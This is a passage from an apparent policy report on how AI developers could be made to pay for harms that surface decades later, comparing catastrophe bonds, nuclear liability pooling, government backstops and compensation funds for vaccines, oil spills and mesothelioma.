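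AI developers have stronger reasons to keep quiet. Details of a model's weaknesses could help hackers, and plaintiffs in a 2052 lawsuit could use a risk disclosure made to investors in 2027 as evidence.

Even a well-informed investor would need someone to estimate the risk. The sponsor of a hurricane bond is usually an insurer that has already assessed thousands of houses. Under the proposal, AI developers would bypass insurers and sell their risk directly to investors. AI Frontiers has also published the objection that bond investors, like insurers, rely on past losses, of which AI has few. Trout and colleagues conclude that bonds can't replace standards, underwriting and audits. Weil co-wrote their report, although it states that its authors don't all endorse every claim.

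The bonds would probably work better on top of insurance than in place of it. An insurer could examine the developers, pay the first losses itself and sell a bond to cover larger ones. Investors would then be relying on an insurer that also stood to lose money if its examination was careless.

### What the price could reveal

Reti and Weil also see the bonds as a source of information. They argue that if investors refused to buy them at plausible prices, an AI catastrophe might be more likely than developers or regulators had assumed.

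A high price could have other causes, though. A 12 percent coupon implies an expected loss of 2 percent a year if investors want a multiple of six times the expected loss, but 4 percent if they want a multiple of three. The fall in Beazley's multiples shows that investors can change that multiple within about a year. Investors may also refuse to buy because they don't understand the trigger or already own too many technology shares.

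Comparing developers would be more useful. If two of them sold bonds with the same trigger and maturity, and one had to pay 14 percent while the other paid 10, investors would probably think the first was less safe. But they would be judging only the chance of a payout before the bonds matured. The risk of a chatbot making its users ill in 2045 would not raise the coupon on a bond that matured in 2030.

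## Nuclear power's pooled cover and the plans to copy it for AI

US nuclear operators mostly pay after an accident, whereas buyers of catastrophe bonds put up their money beforehand. If any large American reactor has a serious enough accident, every operator has to contribute, up to about $15 billion in total. Several writers want AI developers to make a similar commitment to help pay for harm caused by any one of them. Such promises cost little while nothing goes wrong, but someone with a late claim can collect only if the companies that made them can still pay.

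### Who pays for a reactor accident

In the 1950s power companies were wary of owning reactors because the damages from one accident could ruin them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits operators' liability and requires them to arrange in advance how they would cover it. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A pool collects a retrospective premium from its members only after a loss.

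| Source of money | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums of up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| A 5 percent surcharge on those premiums, if needed | About $750 million |
| Congress | Whatever it decides to provide |

The industry's liability therefore stops at about $16.3 billion. If damages exceed that, the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, which contains the act, commits Congress to do what is necessary for "full and prompt compensation", without specifying where the money would come from.

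Suppose an accident causes $3 billion of damage. The site's insurers pay $500 million, and every operator in the country, including the one at fault, owes about $26 million for each reactor it runs. No operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the maximum of $158 million per reactor would take more than six years. If victims needed the money sooner, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could ask Congress for an advance, to be repaid with interest from later premiums.

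The arrangement costs little to run. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a study for the commission, reports that operators paid $30,000 per reactor in 2019 to maintain the retrospective programme. The 25-year insurance policy in the earlier example cost $459 million, mostly because it needed $500 million of capital behind it. Nuclear operators avoid that cost because they can keep using their money until it is needed for claims, but victims bear the risk that an operator can't pay.

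Under the official policy form, *§ 140.109 Appendix I* of the Code of Federal Regulations, insurers cover only the premiums they actually collect, plus a limited amount of their own money. Arceneaux and colleagues put the insurers' own share at $30 million for one accident. The commission can also guarantee the premiums, and in return it can demand a claim on the plant and its revenue or the right to revoke the plant's licence. Who could pay became a more pressing question when limited liability companies began to own reactors, and GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* reviewed the insurance rules for those companies.

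The cover beyond private insurance is untested because no US accident has cost more than the private insurance covers. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers had money available for evacuees by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

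The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that US operators would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident involving three reactors.

### Making one company answer for everyone

A reactor operator's insurance covers anyone whose fault contributed to an accident, apart from the federal government. If a faulty valve causes a meltdown, a victim can sue the valve's maker, but the operator's policy pays. Lawyers call this economic channelling. Many other countries use legal channelling, under which victims can sue only the operator.

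All other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. An insurer that puts $20 million into the nuclear pool therefore knows that a meltdown won't also bring claims under thousands of its home and business policies. AI insurers lack that assurance as long as most of their exposure comes from policies that don't mention AI.

After a severe release of radiation, which the act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators also give up most of their legal defences. They can't argue that they were careful or that the victim was careless, but the victim still has to prove that radiation caused the injury. The threshold for a severe release is high, and the commission decided that the Three Mile Island accident didn't meet it.

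### How the insurers judge a reactor

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the $500 million policies, had 23 member companies in 2019. Arceneaux and colleagues got much of their information about insurance from the pool, which has an interest in looking good. By their figures, the pool offered $60 million of cover when it began, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. That $60 million was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the actual 2019 limit of $450 million. Private insurers had not increased their commitment in real terms for six decades, and the extra money came from operators.

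Nuclear cover is cheap, though. The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22 percent of the $500 million limit. Under Reti and Weil's bond proposal, AI developers would pay $50 million a year, about 45 times as much, for at most $500 million of cover. Some of the difference comes from the high returns bond investors want, but nuclear insurers also have almost seventy years of experience with reactors.

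The pool bases each premium mainly on the reactor's size and on how many people and how much property are nearby. It then adjusts the premium up or down for the reactor's operating record, including radiation releases and trouble with the regulator. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* says that its engineers inspect plants to gather information for setting premiums and recommend ways to reduce the risk of a loss. An operator has little control over the people and property nearby, so running the plant safely affects only part of the premium.

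The pool also puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve, holds it for ten years, and then refunds some of it to the operator. The refund depends on the whole industry's claims, so an operator gains a little when its competitors have fewer claims. Operators got back 92 percent of the reserve premiums they paid in 2008, but only 21.5 percent of those they paid in 1989.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders, insures damage to the plant itself. The commission requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of this cover to pay for stabilizing and decontaminating the reactor, and only NEIL sells it. NEIL's members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that the institute once got a utility's two top executives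 fired by showing the board and the regulator warnings that the executives had ignored.

A mutual with few members is poorly diversified. Weiss Ratings puts NEIL's largest exposure to a single risk at 43.1 percent of its capital and calls this excessive. NEIL also took on 27.1 percent of American Nuclear Insurers' liability exposure in 2019, and American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes a pool that reinsures NEIL's property risks. One accident could therefore hurt both insurers twice, a smaller version of the circular reinsurance that damaged Lloyd's.

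### A cancer diagnosed 25 years later

Radiation can cause cancer decades after exposure, so lawmakers had to decide how long after an accident victims could sue. The 1966 version of the act, published by GovInfo, stopped operators from using state filing deadlines to block a suit brought within three years of the victim discovering the injury and its cause, but this protection ended ten years after the accident. Congress later removed the ten-year limit.

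The insurance still has time limits, though. Arceneaux and colleagues explain that the standard policy covers claims made up to ten years after it ends or, for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, up to 20 years after the accident. The retrospective premiums follow the terms of that policy, so the same limits probably apply to the $15 billion.

This could weaken the claim of a patient who discovers a cancer 25 years after a meltdown. Under the U.S. Code, operators give up their defences only for claims that fall within the terms of their insurance or an indemnity agreement. If the policy's 20 years have passed, the operator could probably argue that it wasn't at fault or that the state's deadline for suing has expired.

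| Rules | Time allowed for a slow-developing illness | Patient diagnosed 25 years after a severe accident |
|---|---|---|
| US act, 1966 version | Three years from discovery, and at most ten from the accident | Depends on state law |
| US act today | Three years from discovery | In time under the act, if insurance still covers the claim |
| American Nuclear Insurers' policy | 20 years from the accident | Probably too late |
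| Paris and Vienna conventions, original versions | Usually ten years from the accident | Usually too late |
| Paris and Vienna conventions, revised versions | 30 years from the accident | In time, if the patient sues promptly |

The policy works better for slow leaks and ordinary exposure. It normally runs without a break from the start of a plant's operation until after the owner has dismantled the plant, so nobody has to work out which year's insurer pays. In the decade before the 2021 study, people made claims over exposure dating back to the 1960s. A continuous policy would suit an AI model too, and could run, for example, from the model's release until 25 years after the developer retired it. But the nuclear policy has a single limit for the plant's whole life, so early claims reduce what is left for later ones unless the insurers agree to restore the limit.

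US law also protects late claimants from having earlier claims use up the money. If damages may exceed the industry's limit, total payouts can't go above 15 percent of that limit, or about $2.4 billion, without a court's approval. The plan for distributing the rest has to set aside money for illnesses that haven't yet been diagnosed.

Late claimants still have to prove their case under state law. Mondaq's *Latent Effects Compensation Under the Price-Anderson Act* notes that policymakers, scientists and the industry have long accepted that this is hard, and that a presidential commission studied the problem at length in 1990.

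Countries that follow the revised Paris and Vienna conventions, the main international treaties on nuclear liability, give people 30 years to claim for death or personal injury and ten for other damage. The revised Paris Convention, which also makes operators liable for at least €700 million, took effect only in 2022, almost 18 years after governments signed it. One difficulty was that insurers were reluctant to cover personal injury claims made more than ten years after an accident. The British government was prepared to provide the missing cover itself and charge operators for it.

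The nuclear precedent is discouraging for AI. Nuclear insurers had decades of inspection records, a well-studied cause of illness and an accident with a known date, yet many didn't want to cover claims made 10 to 30 years after the accident. An insurer covering a chatbot that slowly harms its users would have none of these advantages.

### Four plans for AI

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Critics have objected that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, involve centralized control, clear physical constraints and distinct disasters. The paper replies that it is comparing AI to civilian power plants. This only partly answers the objection, because power plants also have all three features.

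In the 2024 paper, Trout proposes that frontier developers bear strict, exclusive and limited liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, only the developer would be liable, and the law would cap the developer's total liability. Developers would have to insure against this liability.

Trout argues for compulsory insurance partly because the developers who most underestimate the danger may win the market. A premium makes them pay now for a cost they would otherwise ignore, which matters most when harms surface late.

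Harms that surface decades later are hard to fit into the definition of a critical occurrence. Trout suggests criteria such as the size of the loss, the type of technical failure and whether the event involved chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A chemical attack would clearly count, but a chatbot that left thousands of children with lasting psychological problems might qualify only decades later, once someone had added up the losses. Even then, the nuclear model would exclude many of these children, because courts applying the Price-Anderson Act have rejected claims for purely emotional harm.

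In the longer 2025 article, Trout argues for a "narrow, deep and restrictive" insurance mandate. It would cover only catastrophic risks, leave routine ones to the ordinary market and stop developers from meeting the requirement with a captive. The aim is for a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major developers. Trout doesn't expect one to form unless lawmakers intervene. The ban on captives makes sense for late claims because a captive depends heavily on its parent.

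Trout focuses on accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish companies that sell them dangerous products. But if a chatbot's harms take twenty years to appear, its users can't take their business elsewhere in time, so they need outside pressure on the developer as much as bystanders do.

Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) instead proposes that the industry share whatever a failed developer can't pay. If a developer owed $10 billion and had $4 billion left, it would pay the $4 billion, and four surviving competitors splitting the rest equally would owe $1.5 billion each. Unlike a nuclear operator, the developer at fault loses everything it has before the others pay anything. This gives it a stronger reason to be careful, at least if it expects to still exist when the claims arrive.

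For the largest risks, Trout and colleagues suggest in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* combining a mutual for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops. The natural order would be for the mutual to pay first, then the bondholders and finally the government.

The table assumes that a developer released a harmful chatbot in 2027 and dissolved in 2040, and that researchers discovered the harm in 2052.

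| Plan | Who might pay in 2052 |
|---|---|
| Limited, strict and exclusive liability (Trout, 2024) | The developer's insurer, if its policy still covers the claim and the harm counts as a critical occurrence |
| Narrow mandate (Trout, 2025) | The mutual or specialized insurer, if it agreed to cover former members' models |
| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | The surviving developers |
| Mutual, bonds and backstop (Trout and colleagues) | The mutual on the same condition, then the government; bonds sold in 2027 would have matured |

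Exclusive liability could make this case worse. Under ordinary law, the victim could at least try to sue the start-up that built an app on the model. If only the dissolved developer were liable and its insurance had run out, there would be nobody to sue. The American version of channelling is safer for victims, because other companies remain liable even though the operator's policy pays for them.

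### Five developers instead of 95 reactors

To raise as much as the nuclear operators would, each of five AI developers would have to promise about $3.2 billion, 19 times what an operator promises for one reactor. Anthropic could pay that now from money on hand, but a smaller developer might not be able to. If the company that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other four would owe about $3.9 billion each.

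One advantage of a small pool is that each member pays more of the damage it causes. An operator with one reactor in the nuclear pool pays only a ninety-fifth of the damage above its private cover, however careless it was, while a careless developer in an AI pool of five would pay a fifth. Each developer would also pay much more for harm caused by the other four, and would have fewer companies to monitor. Reddy argues that retrospective premiums gave nuclear operators a strong reason to monitor one another, which partly explains why they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

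The premiums probably weren't the main reason. If there were a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that used up the whole pool, the expected cost would be about $158,000 per reactor a year, a trivial sum for a power company. Power companies were likely more afraid that one more accident would turn the public and regulators against every reactor. AI developers may share less of this fear, since a scandal at one chatbot company could send its users to another.

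Reddy also doubts that insurers could price the risk yet. Trout expects insurers to do as nuclear insurers did and study the causes of possible disasters instead of relying on past claims. This could work for a known danger such as a chemical attack, but it would help less with an injury that nobody has thought of.

### Paying for another company's old model

Because a nuclear accident has a date, regulators know which reactors were in the pool that day and can start collecting premiums at once, even if the resulting cancers appear decades later. Harm that a chatbot causes slowly has no such date. If the harm came to light in 2052, a pool that billed its current members would charge a company founded in 2045 for a model released in 2027. Names who joined Lloyd's in 1980 similarly complained about being charged for policies from 1955.

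The pool could instead bill the companies that were members in 2027, in proportion to their size that year. That would be fairer, but some of them might have dissolved or left the industry by 2052.

Leaving is harder for a nuclear operator, which can't move its reactor and needs a licence to run it. Even so, American Nuclear Insurers says that only operating reactors contribute to the retrospective pool, so the pool shrinks when plants close. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists one exception, San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which still takes part even though it shut down in 1992. Regulators could make AI developers keep contributing after they stop training frontier models, but regulators would need some power over companies that no longer need their permission.

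A better plan would collect some of the money early. Suppose a law required a mutual with five members to have $2 billion ready for late claims in 2052. At 3 percent interest, each member could deposit $191 million in 2027 or pay about $11 million a year for 25 years. A large developer could easily afford the yearly payments, but after ten years the fund would hold only about $630 million. Retrospective premiums could cover the gap in the early years, when most of the original members would probably still exist. If no claims came, the mutual could refund the money after 25 years, as the nuclear insurers do after ten.

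The mutual would still have to guess whether $2 billion was enough. It would also need rules to stop members from voting themselves an early refund, which would be tempting after fifteen years with few or no claims.

### Is a cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say its liability cap subsidizes the nuclear industry by sparing it the full cost of a disaster. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a secure source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide.

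Trout defends a liability cap for AI by arguing that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a law that set the cap well above those assets and required insurance would leave victims better off. Trout also thinks that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would do little to make developers more careful and would mostly lead them to scale back their work.

The first argument depends on the cap being higher than what developers can afford, and the largest developers are now very rich. If Anthropic caused $60 billion of damage, it could in principle pay in full from its $131 billion, but a $16.3 billion cap copied from the nuclear industry would save it at least $43.7 billion. To avoid a subsidy, lawmakers would have to set the cap much higher or raise it as developers grew.

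The argument for a cap on liability is stronger for claims in 2052, because a developer that is rich today may have nothing by then, which would make unlimited liability worth little. But a cap would help victims only if it led an insurer or a pool to promise money that would otherwise be unavailable.

Lower insurance requirements for small companies can also act as a subsidy. Reactors below 100 megawatts don't have to join the retrospective pool. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors that might need only one policy of up to $74 million. The federal government would pay for further damage until the total reached $560 million. If an AI law applied only above a certain amount of computing power, some developers would train their models using just below that amount.

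### Competitors and borders

An AI mutual would bring together competing companies. To set premiums, its staff would need to know about each member's unreleased models and safety problems. If they passed this information on, members could use it to slow a rival or agree on release dates. An independent team of underwriters, with a duty not to share what they learned, would reduce that risk.

Trout suggests regulating premiums or using a mutual to keep a monopoly insurer from overcharging. A mutual has little reason to overcharge its members, but they might want to keep newcomers out. If the law required developers to have cover and only the mutual sold it, established companies could block a competitor by calling it too risky to insure. US insurers have a partial exemption from federal antitrust law, but it doesn't protect boycotts. Lawmakers could require the mutual to give reasons for a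 refusal and let a regulator overrule it.

National borders are another difficulty for an AI pool. After a US nuclear accident, the federal court in the district where it happened can hear all the claims. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives patients false information, the local company may be liable, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. A US pool might not cover those patients, and a foreign developer outside the pool could injure Americans without having paid into it.

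Tran also questions whether public money should back private AI risks as it does for vaccines and nuclear power, where the public benefit is clearer. Some AI products could also have a clear public benefit. A government might reasonably guarantee compensation for a model that helps hospitals find cancers but not for a companion chatbot. But one general-purpose model can do both jobs, so the mutual and any government backing it would have to decide which uses to cover.

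## Government backstops and compensation funds

By 2052 a developer, its insurer and the other members of its pool might all be gone, but the government will probably still exist. Governments already pay for some losses that private insurers can't or won't cover. A British scheme for people who can't trace their employer's insurer is a closer match for claims that arrive decades late than the much larger US terrorism insurance program. Writers on AI often cite the US program, but Congress designed it for sudden disasters.

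### Terrorism insurance since 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, most US business policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money, and they began to exclude terrorism. People feared this would cause wide economic damage because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) notes, insurance can be a significant factor in lending decisions. The 2002 act requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the federal government to reimbursing part of what insurers pay out.

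Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies the attack and the year's insured terrorism losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the lines of insurance the act covers, and the Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives a yearly limit of $100 billion for the government and insurers combined.

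Suppose an attack costs five insurers $2 billion each, and each collected $4 billion in premiums the year before. Each insurer pays the first $800 million of its loss and a fifth of the remaining $1.2 billion, for a total of $1.04 billion. The Treasury pays the other $960 million of each insurer's loss, or $4.8 billion across all five.

Insurers pay the government nothing in advance for this promise. After an attack, the Treasury recovers money through a surcharge on commercial premiums, called recoupment. Under the 2025 figures, it would have to collect 140 percent of the gap between what insurers bore and either about $53.3 billion or the total insured loss, whichever is smaller. In the example, the gap is $4.8 billion, so the Treasury would collect $6.7 billion, more than it paid.

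If a very large attack cost $100 billion and insurers bore $40 billion, the Treasury would pay the other $60 billion but would be required to recover only $18.6 billion. It could choose to recover the rest through a surcharge of at most 3 percent. Trout and colleagues call the scheme a straight subsidy, which seems right for the largest attacks. After smaller attacks, taxpayers would come out ahead and other policyholders would bear the cost.

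The Treasury has never certified an attack or paid a claim. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers, excluding captive insurers, earned $64.1 billion for terrorism cover from 2003 through 2025. It reports that 75 percent of eligible policies include some terrorism cover. It concludes that private insurers couldn't absorb the risk alone.

The federal terrorism insurance backstop expires at the end of 2027. The Senate voted on 28 September to extend it until 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House had already passed an extension by 373 votes to 15 (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). The House committee's version would raise the minimum loss for certifying an attack from $5 million to $10 million in 2029, while the Senate bill began as a simple extension.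 As of early December, the two chambers had not agreed on one text.

An AI accident wouldn't qualify for the federal terrorism insurance backstop, which covers only acts committed to coerce the public or influence the government. A chemical attack planned with a model might qualify. But many business policies effectively exclude chemical and biological attacks, and the Treasury reimburses insurers only for claims they pay. Injured employees would be better off, because state law doesn't let workers' compensation insurers exclude terrorism.

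Congress used a separate taxpayer-funded program, the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, for the illnesses that followed the 2001 attacks. The fund closed in 2003, before many rescue workers fell ill. Congress reopened it in 2011 and later extended the deadline for claims to 2090.

### Vaccine injuries and oil spills

In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several vaccine makers out of the US market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault compensation programme, which has since paid out more than $5 billion. Manufacturers fund it through a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against, so the tax on a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25.

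A person seeking compensation for a vaccine injury applies to a federal court, where officials called special masters decide the claim. The applicant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If the injury is on an official list and the symptoms began within the listed time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. An applicant can receive up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, plus medical costs and lost earnings.

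The tax originally varied with risk. In 1988 it was $4.56 for the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, which accounted for many of the claims, and 29 cents for the polio vaccine. Congress switched to the flat rate in 1997, which halved the tax on the combined vaccine and more than doubled the tax on the polio vaccine. Even the old tax depended only on the type of vaccine, so a manufacturer could not lower its tax by making a safer version.

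The deadline is also harsh for slow injuries. People have three years from the first symptom to apply, even if nobody yet knows that the vaccine could be the cause. Melissa Cloer had her first symptoms of multiple sclerosis in 1997 and learned of a possible link to her hepatitis B vaccine in 2004. She applied in 2005, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that she was too late. When officials add an injury to the list, people get two more years to apply, but only for injuries from the previous eight years. An AI programme with the same rules would reject most people whose injuries took decades to explain.

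The US oil spill fund has a more generous deadline of three years from when claimants could reasonably have discovered the damage and its link to the spill. Claimants normally ask the polluter first and can turn to the Coast Guard, which runs the fund, if the polluter doesn't settle within 90 days. The fund also pays when nobody knows whose oil it was. It then tries to recover the money from the polluter, if one can be identified.

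Refiners and importers paid 9 cents a barrel into the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund under a law that ran to the end of 2025. The charge was the same whatever the condition of the tanker carrying the oil. Congress had earlier let the charge lapse for all of 2019, and a fund that has to collect money for 25 years could face similar gaps. The fund covers cleanup, damaged property and lost income, but not illness.

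### When nobody can trace the insurer

People with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, often fall ill after the employer that exposed them has closed. In Britain they can still claim from the employer's old liability insurer if they can identify it. Such insurance became compulsory only in 1972, and many records have disappeared.

The Mesothelioma Act 2014 created a compensation scheme for people with mesothelioma. Applicants must show that an employer negligently exposed them to asbestos and that they can't sue the employer or its insurer. They have three years from diagnosis to apply, however long ago the exposure was. An administrator decides each claim and pays successful applicants a fixed sum based on their age, typically more than £100,000.

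Insurers that sell employers' liability cover today pay for the scheme through a levy based on market share. An insurer that entered the market in 2010 therefore helps pay for exposure in 1965. Supporters argued that this was fair because the industry as a whole had kept the premiums from policies that nobody can trace.

| Scheme | Who pays in | Who decides claims | How late a claim may come | Do contributions vary with risk? |
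|---|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorism insurance | Nobody in advance; commercial policyholders after an attack | Treasury certifies the attack, and insurers handle claims | As late as the underlying policy allows | The surcharge can vary by line of insurance and area |
| US vaccine injury programme | Vaccine makers, 75 cents per disease per dose | Special masters at a federal court | Usually three years from the first symptom | Not since 1997 |
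| US oil spill fund | Refiners and importers, 9 cents a barrel under the law that ran to the end of 2025 | Coast Guard | Three years from when the damage and its cause were discoverable | No |
| UK mesothelioma scheme | Current employers' liability insurers, by market share | Scheme administrator, with a right of appeal | Three years from diagnosis | No |

After a terrorist attack, a business knows what happened and which policy it holds, but its insurer may not have enough money to pay. The mesothelioma scheme, by contrast, helps people who have nobody to sue. It receives only a few hundred applications a year, and its levy comes to tens of millions of pounds, which a large insurer could pay by itself. A $100 billion federal backstop would not help these applicants unless it also paid people who have no policy to claim on.

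The British scheme would be hard to copy for a chatbot that damaged people's mental health, because depression, unlike mesothelioma, has many causes. A fund could instead pay each person according to the probability that the chatbot caused their illness. In the earlier example, the chatbot caused 50 of the 150 cases of a disorder among heavy users. If a proven case were worth $300,000, the fund could pay each of the 150 people $100,000. The total of $15 million would match the harm the chatbot did, but 100 people would be paid for an illness it didn't cause, and the other 50 would get a third of what they were owed.

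A levy on insurers also needs insurers that sell the cover. If they exclude AI harms, developers would have to pay the levy themselves.

In 2011 British insurers set up a tracing office with a database of employers' liability policies. A similar register of every policy sold to a frontier AI developer would be cheap to create and would at least let a claimant in 2052 find out which insurer to ask.

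### A government insurer for AI developers

None of the four schemes charges a company more for being careless. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes one that would, with the government covering developers for disasters too large for private insurers. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its methods, would have to join and pay a fee for each training run.

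A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the probability of each in a regular survey. Because developers have a reason to play down the risks, the survey would reward experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An expert's reward is higher if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

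Suppose 30 percent of the experts say that a disaster has at least a 1 percent chance of happening, but the group expected only 15 percent to say so. Those 30 percent would earn a bonus. In theory, experts who believe that most of the others are honest earn the most by answering honestly themselves. Trout would also recruit mostly independent experts, and might exclude a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee.

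The method has an advantage for late harms because it can reward experts immediately, whereas a bet on whether a chatbot will make people ill by 2052 couldn't pay out until then. But the scoring compares experts only with one another, so it wouldn't reveal a mistake they all shared.

Developers would pay the fee before anyone was hurt. Suppose the experts estimated a 0.1 percent chance that a training run would lead to a $100 billion disaster. A fee equal to the expected damage would be $100 million, and a developer that halved the risk would save $50 million. In the earlier example of a private 25-year policy, halving the risk cut the price by less than 3 percent, because most of the price was the cost of the insurer's capital, which the government wouldn't have to charge for.

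However, Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, which could weaken this incentive. Trout also criticizes the old federal fees for nuclear reactors because they depended on a plant's power output and gave operators no other reason to be careful. A companion chatbot for children can do harm without an unusually large model. The fee would reward safer products only if the survey also covered each developer's precautions.

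Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to those with several backers. Under the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. It would add nothing if a single developer gave the full $4 million.

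This seems a good way to pay for research that helps every developer. But fees spent in 2027 can't compensate anyone in 2052, so a late claimant would depend on the government in office then to keep the promise.

### A federal layer above private cover

CSIS recommends a federal backstop that would pay only after private insurance and an industry pool had been used up, as with nuclear reactors. It describes a version with about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Under the proposal, Congress would prepare the scheme now but wait for better data on AI losses before setting the details.

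Trout and colleagues argue that a government that commits in advance can ask for something in return, such as premiums, security measures or more openness. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of dangerous capabilities. Those scores would help insurers price the risk of a chemical attack, but not of a slow psychological injury.

CSIS wants the law to specify what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. It cites as a warning the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over a 2017 cyberattack. They argued about whether an exclusion for acts of war applied, and didn't settle the roughly $1.4 billion case until January 2024.

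Even a clear definition could exclude harm that accumulates slowly. If a chatbot caused $1 billion of injury spread evenly over twenty years, the yearly loss would be $50 million, a quarter of the terrorism scheme's threshold. Congress could add up losses by product instead of by year, but insurers might then wait decades to find out whether the government would pay.

Congress doesn't appear to have considered a bill for an AI backstop in 2026. CSIS says that the US government has no stated position on whether AI insurance should expand or contract, while China is building a national risk-reserve system. The closest official US discussion is about cyberattacks. In response to a Treasury request for comments, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, called for a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber risk (FDD, 2026). The Federal Insurance Office said in its report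 the following month that the area needed further evaluation.

### Is there already a promise to rescue AI developers?

Charity hazard occurs when a company takes less care because it expects the government to rescue it or pay for the damage it causes. It resembles moral hazard, except that the company hasn't bought insurance.

Trout argues that governments already carry this risk, because nobody would believe a promise to refuse help after a disaster. In the 2025 article, Trout gives two conditions for charity hazard in frontier AI: a disaster must be large enough to force an emergency response, and the industry must be important enough for the government to prop it up. Trout thinks AI meets the first condition and increasingly seems to meet the second. If so, a formal scheme could charge developers for protection they now get free. It could also attract private money, just as federal backstops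 led insurers to take on more nuclear and terrorism risk.

But a formal promise can also make a rescue more likely. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the government would pay $50 billion of the developer's damages after a disaster. The expected help is $20 billion. A law guaranteeing the payment would raise that to $50 billion, further weakening the developer's incentive to be careful. Charging a fee for the guarantee would restore that incentive only if the developer could lower the fee by being more careful.

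Government backstops have a poor record on moral hazard. Trout notes that the terrorism and nuclear schemes didn't try to price risk individually, and cites a study that found signs of moral hazard among US insurers compared with insurers in similar terrorism schemes abroad. The US terrorism scheme may have made insurers less careful without ever paying a claim, so CSIS seems wrong to argue that an AI backstop would cost nothing if nobody ever needed it.

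The effect also depends on whether the government rescues the victims or the company. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services, but Trout's brief review found little sign of lasting government charity toward them. A fund that pays victims and then bills the developer shouldn't make the developer much less careful, provided the developer can still pay by then. Trout adds that a disaster could lead to tougher regulation instead of a bailout.

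The argument that governments already implicitly promise a bailout is much weaker for late harms. Governments often act quickly when a sudden disaster threatens an industry, but people who fall ill slowly can wait decades for help. Britain's mesothelioma scheme, for example, began in 2014 and excludes anyone diagnosed before 25 July 2012. A developer in 2027 has little reason to count on a bailout in 2052, so a law guaranteeing one would give it a mostly new benefit.

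A fund for people whose injuries surface late would pose less of this danger if it could recover its payments from any developer that still existed. Developers could finance the fund through a yearly levy. But a flat levy, like those on vaccines and oil, would cost a developer the same whether or not it had looked for slow-emerging harms before releasing its model.

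## Whether insurance would make AI developers more careful about late harms

A private insurer can charge careful developers less, which a flat levy can't do. Legal scholars have argued for more than a decade about how often insurers reduce harm this way, and whether the gain outweighs moral hazard. Most of their evidence concerns losses that surface quickly, with exceptions such as studies of Michigan's fuel tanks and Texas's oil wells. Most of insurers' tools work less well when a claim arrives decades after deployment.

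### The case that insurers reduce harm

In their 2012 article *Outsourcing Regulation*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can make their customers more careful. Once a customer has paid the premium, every accident the customer avoids saves the insurer money. Insurers also handle thousands of claims, so they often know better than the customer which precautions are worth the cost.

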